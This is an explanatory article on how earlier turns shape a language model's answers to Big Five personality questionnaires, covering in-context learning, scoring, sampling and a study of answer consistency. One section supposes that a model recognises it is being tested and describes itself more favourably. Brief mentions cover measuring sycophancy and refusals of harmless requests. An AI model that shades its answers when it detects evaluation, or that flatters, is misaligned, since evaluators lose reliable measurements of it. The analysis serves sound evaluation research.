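# How conversation history changes a language model's answers in multi-turn evaluations

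## How a model is questioned in series, and what counts as a stable answer

Researchers often test a large language model by giving it a questionnaire that psychologists or pollsters wrote for people. The model rates statements about its own personality or picks a side on a political question, and the researchers turn its replies into scores. A fixed set of questions that share a score is an instrument, and each question in it is an item. An evaluator can ask each item in a fresh conversation or ask them all in the same one. In the same conversation, the model receives the earlier questions and its own earlier answers as input each time it answers a new item. This earlier material is the conversation history, and any change it causes in a later answer is a carry-over effect.

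Evaluators usually treat the final scores as measures of the model itself, such as how agreeable or cautious it is, so it matters whether earlier questions affected those scores.

### The transcript as input

A chat model keeps nothing in memory between calls, so each request must include the whole transcript. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes each request as "independent and stateless" and illustrates this with a knock-knock joke. The programmer sends three messages at once: the user's "knock knock", the reply "Who's there?", and the user's "Orange". The model continues from there, even though the programmer wrote the "Who's there?" reply. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* tells programmers they can use synthetic replies of this kind, so an evaluator can plant an answer in the history and watch what follows.

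Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their own servers, so that the programmer sends only the new message, but the model's input stays the same. When a programmer chains replies this way, OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) as input.

Many newer models produce hidden reasoning before they reply, and this reasoning is also included in the transcript. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the company's system checks whether anything before a block of reasoning has changed since the model produced it. Programmers should therefore add only to the end of a conversation. An evaluator who edits an earlier answer but keeps the reasoning that follows it may get an error message instead of the next answer.

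### Learning from examples in the input

Feeding a model's answers back in can affect its later answers, because language models are good at picking up patterns from their input. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studied this ability, called in-context learning, in GPT-3. For example, the input might give the instruction "Translate English to French", then the line "sea otter => loutre de mer", and end with "cheese =>". The model has to supply the French for cheese, and the sea otter line shows it what kind of answer to give. Question-and-answer pairs used this way are called few-shot examples. They don't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, but they can still help a good deal. GPT-3 scored 64.3% on a set of trivia questions with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several.

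*The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, notes that practitioners often use "in-context learning" to mean that a model seems to learn a new task from its prompt. A broader definition is more useful here: any change in the output that examples in the input cause, with no change to the weights. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether the model learns something new from the examples or recognises a pattern from its training.

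A half-finished questionnaire has the same layout as a few-shot prompt, with a series of answered questions followed by an unanswered one. Someone chose the answers in the few-shot prompt because they were correct, such as "loutre de mer" for "sea otter" in an English-to-French prompt, whereas the answers in the questionnaire, such as a 4 on "Is talkative", are only what the model produced earlier.

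### Scoring a questionnaire

These tests often use the Big Five Inventory, which has 44 short statements that complete the phrase "I see myself as someone who...". The respondent rates each statement on a Likert scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The statements cover five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness.

Item 1, "Is talkative", and item 21, "Tends to be quiet", both count towards extraversion in the key that PhenX Toolkit's *Protocol* gives, but they point in opposite directions. Item 21 is reverse-keyed: agreement with it lowers the extraversion score. The scorer handles this by replacing an answer $x$ with $6 - x$, so that a 2 on "Tends to be quiet" becomes a 4. The trait score is then a plain average,

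$$S_d = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{i=1}^{N_d} s_i$$

where $N_d$ is the number of items for trait $d$ and $s_i$ is the score on item $i$ after any reversal. On these two items alone, a model that answers 4 and then 2 gets an extraversion score of 4. A model that answers 4 to both gets a 3.

Reverse-keyed items give only limited protection against a respondent who agrees with everything. Extraversion has five ordinary items and three reverse-keyed ones, so a model that answers 5 to all eight scores $(5 \times 5 + 3 \times 1)/8 = 3.5$, which looks like a mildly sociable personality. The evaluator has to look at the raw answers to see that the model gave the same answer every time. Scores can also depend on which key is used. PhenX Toolkit's key for agreeableness leaves out item 42, "Likes to cooperate with others", while the key in *Self Report Measures for Love and Compassion Research* counts it,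 so two evaluators could get different scores from identical answers.

To question a language model, the evaluator has to turn each statement into a prompt. *CAPE* (Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) puts the statement in the second person and asks the model to choose among five lettered options, from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". The options are scored from 5 to 1, or from 1 to 5 for a reverse-keyed item.

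### Three ways to present the same items

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2025), a software package for giving questionnaires to language models, distinguishes three ways of presenting items. In single-item presentation, each item gets a fresh conversation. In sequential presentation, the items come one per turn in the same conversation. In battery presentation, the evaluator puts several items in one prompt and the model answers them all in one reply.

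Take three extraversion items, "Is talkative", "Tends to be quiet" and "Is outgoing, sociable", and suppose that the model answers 4 to the first and 2 to the second. Its input just before it answers "Is outgoing, sociable" depends on the presentation:

| Presentation | Requests | What the model has in view before its third answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-item | 3 | The instructions and "Is outgoing, sociable" |
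| Sequential | 3 | The instructions, "Is talkative", its answer 4, "Tends to be quiet", its answer 2, and "Is outgoing, sociable" |
| Battery | 1 | The instructions, all three statements, and the 4 and the 2 that it has just written in the same reply |

The battery can have carry-over effects even though it has no earlier turns. A language model writes its reply one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the 4 and the 2 are already part of the input when the model gives its third answer. The model also sees "Is outgoing, sociable" before it answers any item, which never happens in sequential presentation. Only single-item presentation rules out both kinds of influence.

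Sandhan and colleagues write the sequential case as $r_t = f(q_t, H_{t-1})$. The answer $r_t$ depends on the current question $q_t$ and on the history $H_{t-1}$, which contains every earlier question and its answer. In single-item presentation, $H_{t-1}$ is empty.

The three arrangements also differ in how many input tokens they use. For a sixteen-question survey, Kreutner and colleagues counted 4,288 input tokens per simulated respondent for single-item presentation, 8,216 for sequential presentation and 723 for the battery. Single-item and sequential presentation both repeat the instructions sixteen times, and sequential presentation also resends a history that grows with every turn. By the last of the Big Five Inventory's 44 items, a model questioned sequentially has processed $44 \times 43 / 2 = 946$ earlier question-and-answer pairs, counting repeats. The battery's low token count makes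 it attractive for large surveys, where the presentation also affects how closely the simulated answers match those of real people.

### Why repeated runs differ

A run is one complete administration of an instrument to a model. Suppose that an evaluator does two runs with identical prompts and gets a 4 on some item in one run and a 3 in the other. The usual cause is sampling. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and then, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, a weighted random draw picks one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. If token $i$ has raw score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

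$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that at temperature 1 the probability is 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "3". Two runs will then agree on this item only 52% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). At temperature 0.5, the probability of "4" rises to about 0.69 and agreement to about 57%. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token, so every run should give "4". Perfect stability at temperature 0 is therefore weaker evidence of a firm answer than it seems, because lowering the temperature hides the 3s without strengthening the model's underlying preference for "4".

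A model's answers to the same prompt can vary even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the sum of three numbers can depend on which two the machine adds first. A server processes many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

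The lab sent Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All thousand responses matched for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the lab rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the results, all thousand responses were identical.

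Such differences can't accumulate much in a one-letter answer. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, attributes the variation that remains at temperature 0 to the few items where a model is almost evenly split between two options. But there can be quite a few such items. When Sandhan and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a 120-item personality test three times at temperature 0, in single-item presentation, its score varied between runs on 16 items. In sequential presentation, a flipped answer can also affect later answers, because it becomes part of the transcript that precedes every later item.

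Evaluators cannot set the temperature to 0 on many recent models. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set it. That study ran GPT-5 three times on the same 43 software requirements to see how much this mattered. The success rate stayed close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements. A trait average can likewise stay steady while the individual answers behind it change.

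### Four meanings of "consistent"

When researchers call a model's answers consistent, they may mean that the model gives the same answer when a question is repeated, that its answer stays the same when the wording or order changes, that its answers fit each other logically, or that they match what the model does outside the test. A model can do very well on one of these and badly on another.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) illustrates all four in a single study. Contreras wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as adding disclaimers or refusing harmless requests, and put each item to 25 models 30 times, always in a new conversation and at temperature 1. The models' scores on the five traits he extracted were highly consistent, correlating at .965 or higher across runs.

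This did not hold when the format changed. Contreras had asked about the same tendencies in two ways, with direct statements and with short scenarios that offered four options. The models' rankings on the two formats were essentially unrelated (the average correlation was −.07). Even a much smaller change can matter. When Kreutner and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in survey questions, the share of answers that stayed the same was 69% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and 8% for Llama 3.1 8B. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may well do better, but any claim of stability has to include what the evaluator varied between runs.

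Logical fit is how consistent the answers within one run are with each other. A model that gives a 5 to both "Is talkative" and "Tends to be quiet" on every run is perfectly repeatable but contradicts itself. Psychologists usually check fit with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that rises towards 1 as the items of a trait vary together across respondents. Contreras got at least .930 on all five traits, which is excellent by the standards of human questionnaires.

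However, the scores barely predicted the models' behaviour. Contreras collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same five traits. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and the human ratings was .09. Llama 4 Maverick's self-report made it slightly less guarded than the average model, but the human raters scored it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) had similarly found that models' self-reports of conventional personality traits were stable but did not consistently predict what the models did in tasks.

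Conversation history also affects how closely a model's behaviour matches its stated intentions. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models what they intended to do in specific tasks and then gave them the tasks. When both parts took place in one conversation, intentions and behaviour correlated at .40 across three of the four tasks, about as well as they do in people. The tasks were then run in separate conversations, with the same settings but no record of the earlier answers. The match collapsed for sycophancy, measured by whether a model goes along with other people's answers. It persisted for implicit bias, which presumably comes from training and does not depend on having the earlier answers in the prompt. At least some of the agreement between intentions and behaviour therefore came from the model's access to its earlier answers.

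A model could give two different answers to the same item, each stable in its own setting. Suppose it rates "Is outgoing, sociable" at 3 on nearly every run in a fresh conversation, and at 4 on nearly every run when the item follows its own answers about being talkative and quiet. More repetitions won't settle which rating the evaluator should report. The 3 has the advantage that no earlier answer influenced it. Sandhan and colleagues would call the fresh conversation a "Disney World test", an artificial setting, because a model in real use nearly always has a conversation behind it. But the series is artificial too, since few real conversations consist of forty personality items in a row.

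## Why earlier answers could change later ones, and what each explanation predicts

At least four explanations could account for a model rating "Is outgoing, sociable" at 4 in the series and at 3 in a fresh conversation. The model may repeat an option simply because it already appears often in the transcript, in which case the 4 has nothing to do with sociability. It may treat the earlier answers as evidence about who is speaking, and continue as that person would. It may tend to keep its answers consistent with each other. Or the growing list of personality items may make it obvious that the model is being tested, and it may answer tests differently from isolated questions.

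### Repetition of labels and formats

Few-shot prompts make a model more likely to give the answers they contain. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled Positive or Negative and had it label new ones. When one label was more common among the four, the model heavily favoured it. The last label also had extra influence. After three Positive reviews and then a Negative one, the model called nearly 90% of new reviews Negative. Zhao and colleagues named these tendencies majority label bias and recency bias. When completing factual sentences such as "Obama was born in", the model also repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, about twice as often as it should have.

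This bias can appear without a real question. After one Negative and one Positive review, Zhao and colleagues put "N/A" where the next review should have been, and the model still gave Positive a probability of 61.8%. On a questionnaire, the same kind of bias would make a 4 more likely after a string of 4s, whatever the next item was about.

That version of GPT-3 is very old, but *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) still lists both biases as known problems, and newer small models can show an extreme form of them. In *In-Context Fixation*, Liu (2026) had six models label short descriptions as "dog" or "cat". When all eight examples were labelled "cat", the models got at most 12% of the dog descriptions right. Qwen3-8B got 42% of them right when seven examples were labelled "cat" and one "dog", but 0% when all eight were labelled "cat". When Liu replaced the labels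 with a mixture of nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", the models put 42–67% of their probability on the nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog". So the models favour the whole set of answers used so far, not only the most common one. By analogy, a model that has answered only with 3s and 4s might stop using 1 and 5.

These were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. When Liu tried a chat model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in its normal chat format, the loss of accuracy shrank to 18 percentage points, though this varied between model families. The chat models that evaluators usually test may therefore be less susceptible.

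Label pull can also be stronger towards one answer than another. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, used Llama-3.1-8B to judge whether another model's answers about videos were correct. They kept those answers fixed and changed only the judge's four examples. Human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted 86.0% with three Yes examples and one No, but 58.0%, close to the human rate, with three No examples and one Yes. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned towards Yes, so No examples had to cancel this lean before they could lower the acceptance rate. The size of the effect is uncertain because they had only one example set for each unequal ratio, and the Yes-heavy set also contained a different mix of question types. However, a second set of videos gave the same pattern. If a personality test works similarly, repetition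 could raise the average score without an equal effect in the opposite direction.

In all these experiments, someone else wrote the examples. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, argue that models imitate their own earlier replies in the same way. They examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. Tokens in a new reply drew heavily on tokens at about the same position in earlier replies. As the conversation grew, the share of attention going to earlier replies rose, while the share going to the user's messages stayed about the same. Copying would produce these attention patterns, but they don't prove that copying causes the answers.

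### Inference about the respondent

The Bayesian account of in-context learning treats examples as clues. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use the prompt "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", "Marie Curie was". The next word could be "brilliant", but the first two lines suggest a list of nationalities, so GPT-3 favours "Polish". On this account, training on long documents teaches a model to work out the hidden concept that connects their sentences, and it does the same with a prompt. If $c$ is the concept, then

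$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{answer} \mid c, \text{prompt})\; p(c \mid \text{prompt})\; dc$$

The model's answer is an average over all the concepts that could have produced the prompt, weighted by how probable each concept is given the examples so far. Xie and colleagues proved that, in a simplified artificial language, such a predictor makes the best possible guesses once it has seen enough examples, provided the concepts are distinct enough.

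On a questionnaire, the hidden concept would be the kind of person who is answering. Take a model that allows for only two kinds. An outgoing respondent agrees with each extraversion item with probability 0.9 and a reserved one with probability 0.3, and at the start the two are equally likely. The model therefore agrees with the first item with probability 0.60. Suppose that it happens to agree with the first three items. Then

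$$P(\text{outgoing} \mid \text{3 agreements}) = \frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3 + 0.3^3} = \frac{0.729}{0.756} \approx 0.96$$

and the chance that it agrees with the fourth is $0.96 \times 0.9 + 0.04 \times 0.3 \approx 0.88$. Along the way the chance of agreement goes from 0.60 to 0.75, 0.84 and 0.88. Nothing about the model has changed. A random draw produced the first agreement, and the model then used it as evidence about who was speaking.

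Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found a similar curve in a real model. They filled Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's history with up to 128 answers from an imaginary person, such as a psychopath or a narcissist. Each question asked whether a statement was something the model would say. For half of the statements the persona's answer was Yes, and for the other half it was No, so a model that merely repeated the commonest word would have gained nothing. Yet the model's answers came to match the persona, slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelling off. Bigelow and colleagues describe this with

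$$\log \frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{not persona})} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $N$ is the number of earlier answers, $b$ is the starting belief, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ makes each further answer count for less. The two-respondent example is the special case with $b = 0$, $\gamma = \log 3$ and $\alpha = 0$, as long as every answer is an agreement. With an extra term for direct changes to the model's internal activations, the formula's predictions correlated at .98 with the model's probabilities in settings that the researchers had held out when fitting it.

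This is good evidence that planted answers can convey a character in addition to a favourite word. It is weaker evidence about ordinary questionnaires, because every planted answer fitted the persona perfectly, whereas a model's own answers are usually mixed. The model might also have found the most similar earlier statement and copied its answer, which would not require inferring a character.

### More uniform runs that differ more from each other

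If a model infers a respondent from its own answers, the answers within each run become more alike, but the runs differ more from one another. In the two-respondent model, answering in sequence is mathematically the same as picking one of the two respondents at random before the first item and answering as that person throughout, so some runs come out mostly outgoing and others mostly reserved.

Suppose that the instrument has ten items, and a run's mean is the share of them that the model agrees with. In single-item presentation each answer is an independent draw with probability 0.6, so the standard deviation of the mean is

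$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{10}} \approx 0.155$$

In sequential presentation it is

$$\sqrt{0.3^2 + \frac{0.5(0.9 \times 0.1) + 0.5(0.3 \times 0.7)}{10}} = \sqrt{0.09 + 0.015} \approx 0.324$$

The 0.09 arises because the two respondents' agreement rates are 0.3 above and 0.3 below the average. Adding items reduces the 0.015 but does not change the 0.09.

How steady the model looks then depends on what the evaluator compares:

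| Measure | Single-item | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers in the same run match | 52% | 70% |
| All ten answers in a run match | 0.6% | 19% |
| Answers to the same item in two runs match | 52% | 52% |
| Standard deviation of a run's mean | 0.155 | 0.324 |

Cronbach's alpha would be even more misleading. If the evaluator treated many runs as separate respondents, alpha would be about 0 when items are presented one at a time in separate conversations and about .86 when they are presented in sequence. The higher value would come entirely from the model reading its own earlier answers, but it would look like evidence of a good scale.

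In this example, history only adds variation between runs, so it can never make the run means steadier. Sandhan and colleagues found that history made a personality test's results steadier, and they attribute this to in-context learning. Exact Bayesian inference with sampled answers would not produce that effect without some other factor, such as every run opening with the same few answers.

History also doesn't change the average score in this example. After one agreement the chance of another is 0.75, and after one disagreement the chance of agreement is 0.375. Weighted by how often each happens, the average is $0.6 \times 0.75 + 0.4 \times 0.375 = 0.60$, which equals the initial chance of agreement. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It holds for any Bayesian predictor of data whose order carries no information. When the predictor adds its own samples to the data, its predictions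 don't change on average, because the samples contain no new information.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested whether language models follow this rule. In one experiment, they gave models 50 results from a biased coin and had them generate more. Most of the models stayed close to the rule over the next 25 results but departed from it more often over 100. With other kinds of data, there were clear violations even in short series. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian, at least for the models they tested, which ranged from Llama 2 to GPT-4.

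Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) reply in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that a model can break the exact rule and still make nearly Bayesian predictions. When they mixed 1% random guessing into Qwen2.5-14B's predictions, the result differed from the Bayesian predictions by only 0.011 bits after 256 zeros and ones. That supports the two-respondent example as an approximation. But small errors can add up when a model rereads its own answers during a long questionnaire, so a shift in the average score would not rule out inference about the respondent.

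### Question order as a source of chance

At temperature 0, the model always gives its most likely answer, so changing the question order, rather than random sampling, can make runs diverge.

Suppose that the outgoing respondent agrees with "Is talkative" with probability 0.9 and the reserved one with probability 0.3, as before, but that "Is outgoing, sociable" is harder to agree with, at 0.7 and 0.1. In fresh conversations the model agrees that it is talkative (0.6) and disagrees that it is sociable (0.4). Now put both items in one conversation:

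- "Is talkative" comes first. The model agrees, which raises the probability of the outgoing respondent to 0.75. The chance of agreeing with "Is outgoing, sociable" is then $0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.55$, so the model agrees again.
- "Is outgoing, sociable" comes first. The model disagrees, which lowers the probability of the outgoing respondent to 0.25. The chance of agreeing with "Is talkative" is then $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 0.45$, so the model disagrees again.

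Each item order gives the same result every time, so an evaluator would find perfect stability if they used one order for all runs, but two opposite personalities if they shuffled the items. The martingale property also no longer keeps the average from shifting, because the model is conditioning on its most likely answers instead of a random sample of them.

In this example, the order matters only because it changes the answers. If the evaluator planted a fixed set of answers, an exact Bayesian would reach the same belief in any order. But Zhao and colleagues found that reordering the same four labelled reviews changed GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. Recency bias explains this result more easily than inference about a respondent does.

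### Pressure to agree with oneself

People's survey answers also depend on what they have just said. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll in which 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when asked about him first, and 57% did when asked about him after Al Gore. For Gore, the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% after Clinton. Each man's rating moved towards the other's. Survey researchers call this assimilation, and they call movement away from the earlier answer contrast.

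The simplest model of this is that a respondent repeats the first answer with some probability $r$ and otherwise answers afresh. If the fresh agreement rates are $p_A$ for the first question and $p_B$ for the second, the rate for the second question becomes

$$p_B + r(p_A - p_B)$$

With $r = 0.4$, the model gives 61% for Gore after Clinton and 57% for Clinton after Gore, very close to the poll. One good fit is weak evidence, though. A model of this sort implies that order effects grow with the gap between the two fresh rates, but Kang notes that researchers who looked for this relation in human surveys found a correlation of only .04.

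It is also unclear how much of this comes from a wish to be consistent. Ozkok, Zyphur and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Measurement as a Sequential Process*, explain carry-over between personality items through memory and mood. Answering "Don't talk a lot" may remind people of times they felt withdrawn, which could affect their answer to "Am not interested in other people's problems". The effect should reverse if the second item is worded the other way round, and it should fade as more items follow. They analysed Big Five answers from 8,569 people and found that a statistical model that let earlier answers affect later ones fitted better than the standard model, which does not.

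The human evidence is mixed, though. Earlier studies found that people's answers become more closely tied to the trait being measured as a questionnaire goes on. But *Proximity of Items Does Not Necessarily Affect Their Correlation* reports two failed attempts to replicate the related finding that items correlate more when they are close together. *The Item Context Effect* suggests that earlier questions may matter less in personality scales than in attitude surveys, where people use them as a standard of comparison.

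Language models are trained on text in which speakers mostly stick to what they said a moment ago. This could produce something like self-consistency, even though a model has no mood to carry over and no wish to be consistent. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that models' final answers stayed close to their previous reply whether the earlier conversation had been good or bad, which fits this explanation but fits repetition equally well. Earlier answers don't always make later ones agree with them. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) planted single Yes or No answers and found that they could move the next answer in either direction.

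Self-consistency is easy to confuse with inference about the respondent, but the two differ in whose answers should affect the model. A model that infers a respondent can learn just as much from a transcript of someone else's answers, provided that it has to continue as that person. Self-consistency should only apply to answers that appear as the model's own.

### Recognition that a test is under way

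A single question about being talkative could appear in many kinds of conversation, but twenty items of the form "I see myself as someone who..." are clearly a personality test. If training has taught the model to make a good impression, it might then start to describe itself more favorably. In this explanation, the questions cause the change, and the model's earlier answers have little effect.

People do something similar when the setting gives them a reason to. In *Frame-of-Reference Effects on Personality Scale Scores and Criterion-Related Validity*, people answered a Big Five questionnaire more positively when the instructions presented it as part of a job application, and also when the items referred to work. For language models, the most direct check is to vary how many questions come before an item.

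### What the explanations predict

The table shows what each explanation predicts on its own for a model that has mostly agreed with ordinary extraversion items so far. In a real model, several explanations could apply at once.

| Explanation | Reverse-keyed items | Planted answers | Unrelated questions in the same format | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | It agrees again, which lowers the extraversion score | It drifts towards the planted options, above all frequent and recent ones | Same pull as on related questions | Shift towards the repeated option, perhaps in one direction only |
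| Inference about the respondent | It disagrees, in keeping with an outgoing person | It answers as the person they suggest | Little change, unless the type of person implies an answer | No shift over many sampled runs, but more spread between runs |
| Self-consistency | It disagrees, to avoid contradicting itself | It follows them if they appear as its own | Little or no change | No fixed direction; each run follows its early answers |
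| Test recognition | It gives whichever answer looks better | Their content hardly matters | Change if the questions also look like a test | Shift towards favourable traits as the questions add up |

Reverse-keyed items are the best check on repetition. If a model has agreed that it is talkative and then also agrees that it "tends to be quiet", it is probably repeating its earlier answer. But some people agree with everything on a questionnaire, and the model could have inferred a respondent of that kind. If the model disagrees that it is quiet, the cause could be inference, self-consistency or test recognition. Test recognition would also lead to this answer because being outgoing usually looks better than being quiet.

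Without reverse-keyed items, repetition and inference can predict exactly the same probabilities. Suppose a Bayesian model starts by treating every agreement rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After $k$ agreements in $n$ answers, its probability of agreeing next is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, so three agreements out of three give 0.8. A program that counted the words "agree" and "disagree", added one to each count, and used the resulting proportion of "agree" would give the same number. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) makes the more general point that, when each symbol in a sequence depends on the few before it, the best possible in-context predictor amounts to counting with a small correction.

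Someone who had read eight lines ending in "foo", "vex" or "orb" might well expect the ninth to end in the same sort of word, and that would be an inference about the document. This makes it hard to accept that the nonsense labels count against the Bayesian account, as Liu argues on the grounds that a Bayesian should treat a random mixture of nonsense words as uninformative and go back to "dog".

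A rise in the average extraversion score doesn't show which explanation is right, because it could come from test recognition, a label pull that works in only one direction, or inference that departs from the Bayesian rule. Planted answers help identify test recognition, which predicts the same shift whether the evaluator plants agreements or disagreements. They don't separate inference from self-consistency unless the evaluator also changes whose answers they appear to be, for example by presenting the same transcript once as the model's own replies and once as a stranger's questionnaire that the model has to complete.

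## The experiment that found earlier answers make a personality test steadier

Sandhan and colleagues gave seven models the same personality test with and without conversation history. For most of the models, answers varied less from run to run when the model could read its earlier ones, though the effect was less consistent than their summary suggests. The researchers concluded that the earlier answers act as few-shot examples, but their experiments don't establish what causes the effect.

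### Seven models and 120 items

The test was the Machine Personality Inventory, which has 120 short Big Five statements. For example, "Love to daydream" counts towards openness and "Do not like poetry" counts against it. The models were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini-1.5-Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three sizes of Llama (8, 70 and 405 billion weights), all from 2024 or earlier. In sequential presentation, the context for the last item included the model's 119 earlier answers.

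Each condition had three runs. For a baseline, Sandhan and colleagues did three identical runs at temperature 0. They then changed one thing at a time between the three runs:

- the temperature (0.5, 1 and 1.5)
- the wording of the answer options, so that "Strongly agree" became "Completely Aligned" or "Perfectly Compatible"
- the order of the answer options
- the instruction that introduced each item
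- the wording of the items, so that "Worry about things" became "Have anxiety about situations" or "Stress over issues"

Counting the baseline, that makes $7 \times 6 \times 2 \times 3 = 252$ runs and about 30,000 answers. Each setting had only one run, so it's hard to know how much any figure would change if someone repeated the experiment.

The questions came in the same order in all three runs of a condition. This matters more when the model can see its earlier answers, because runs that open with the same questions will often open with the same answers, and every later answer builds on those. As the example of the outgoing and reserved respondents showed, a model can look stable in one question order and still show the opposite personality in another.

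### Four measures of agreement

The two simplest measures compare the runs item by item. Exact agreement is the percentage of items that got the same score in all three runs. Distance is the average gap between two runs' scores on an item, so a lower distance means steadier answers.

Suppose a test has two extraversion items followed by two neuroticism items. Here are two possible sets of three runs:

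| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Exact agreement | Distance | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 5, 4, 2, 2 | 4, 5, 2, 2 | 5, 4, 2, 2 | 50% | 0.33 | 4.5 in every run | 2 in every run |
| Set B | 5, 4, 2, 2 | 5, 4, 2, 2 | 5, 4, 2, 3 | 75% | 0.17 | 4.5 in every run | 2, 2 and 2.5 |

Set B does better on both measures, but only set A gives the same personality result every time, because its two changes cancel out in the extraversion score.

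Sandhan and colleagues added two measures of their own. Trajectory consistency compares how the scores rise and fall over the course of the test. For each run, they average the scores over four items at a time, subtract the run's mean and divide by its standard deviation. They then fit a smooth curve with a statistical method (Gaussian process regression) that also draws a band of plausible values around the curve. At each item, they divide the width of the region where all three bands overlap by the total width that the bands cover. If the bands run from 0 to 1, from 0.2 to 1.2 and from 0.4 to 1.4, the overlap is 0.6 and the total is 1.4, which gives 0.43. The final score is the average over the whole test,

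$$TC = \frac{1}{x_m}\int_0^{x_m} \frac{W_{\text{int}}(x)}{W_{\text{union}}(x)}\,dx$$

where $x_m$ is the position of the last item, $W_{\text{int}}$ is the overlap and $W_{\text{union}}$ is the total width.

Trait-profile consistency is the same calculation applied to the five trait averages. The averages have no natural order, so Sandhan and colleagues join all 120 possible orderings into a series of 600 numbers for each run.

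Subtracting the mean removes any overall difference in level, so if a model's answers are all one point higher in its second run, the two trajectories are identical even though no answer matches. When Sandhan and colleagues had a program answer a shorter questionnaire at random, it got only 5% exact agreement but still scored 59 out of 100 on trait-profile consistency and 21 on trajectory consistency. A trait-profile score in the sixties is therefore not much better than chance.

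### Gains and losses

History raised exact agreement in 26 of the 35 combinations of model and variation, lowered it in 8 and left it unchanged in 1. Distance improved in 30 of them and trajectory consistency in 27. Trait-profile consistency rose in only 19 and fell in 16. The averages over the five variations show how much the models differ:

| Model | Exact agreement, single-item | Exact agreement, sequential | Trait-profile consistency, single-item | Trait-profile consistency, sequential |
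|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 32.3% | 56.3% | 65.9 | 80.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 58.3% | 78.2% | 79.1 | 84.5 |
| Gemini-1.5-Flash | 57.8% | 68.2% | 80.6 | 78.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 35.0% | 48.5% | 77.6 | 68.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.3% | 32.7% | 79.6 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.0% | 72.7% | 76.1 | 86.4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 51.8% | 53.5% | 84.2 | 86.9 |

On average across all seven models, conversation history raised exact agreement between individual answers from 45% to 59%. It raised the consistency of the trait profile, which is what most evaluators report, only from 78 to 80.

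GPT-4-Turbo made one of the biggest gains when the answer options were in a different order. Its exact agreement rose from 45% to 91%, and the average distance between runs fell from 0.99 to 0.18. Repetition of earlier answer letters could account for much of this gain. When Sandhan and colleagues reversed the options, they moved the letters along with the text, so the list began with "E) Strongly disagree" and ended with "A) Strongly agree", and B meant "agree" in every version. A model that tended to repeat letters it had already used would therefore give similar scores in all three runs, as long as the runs started out alike.

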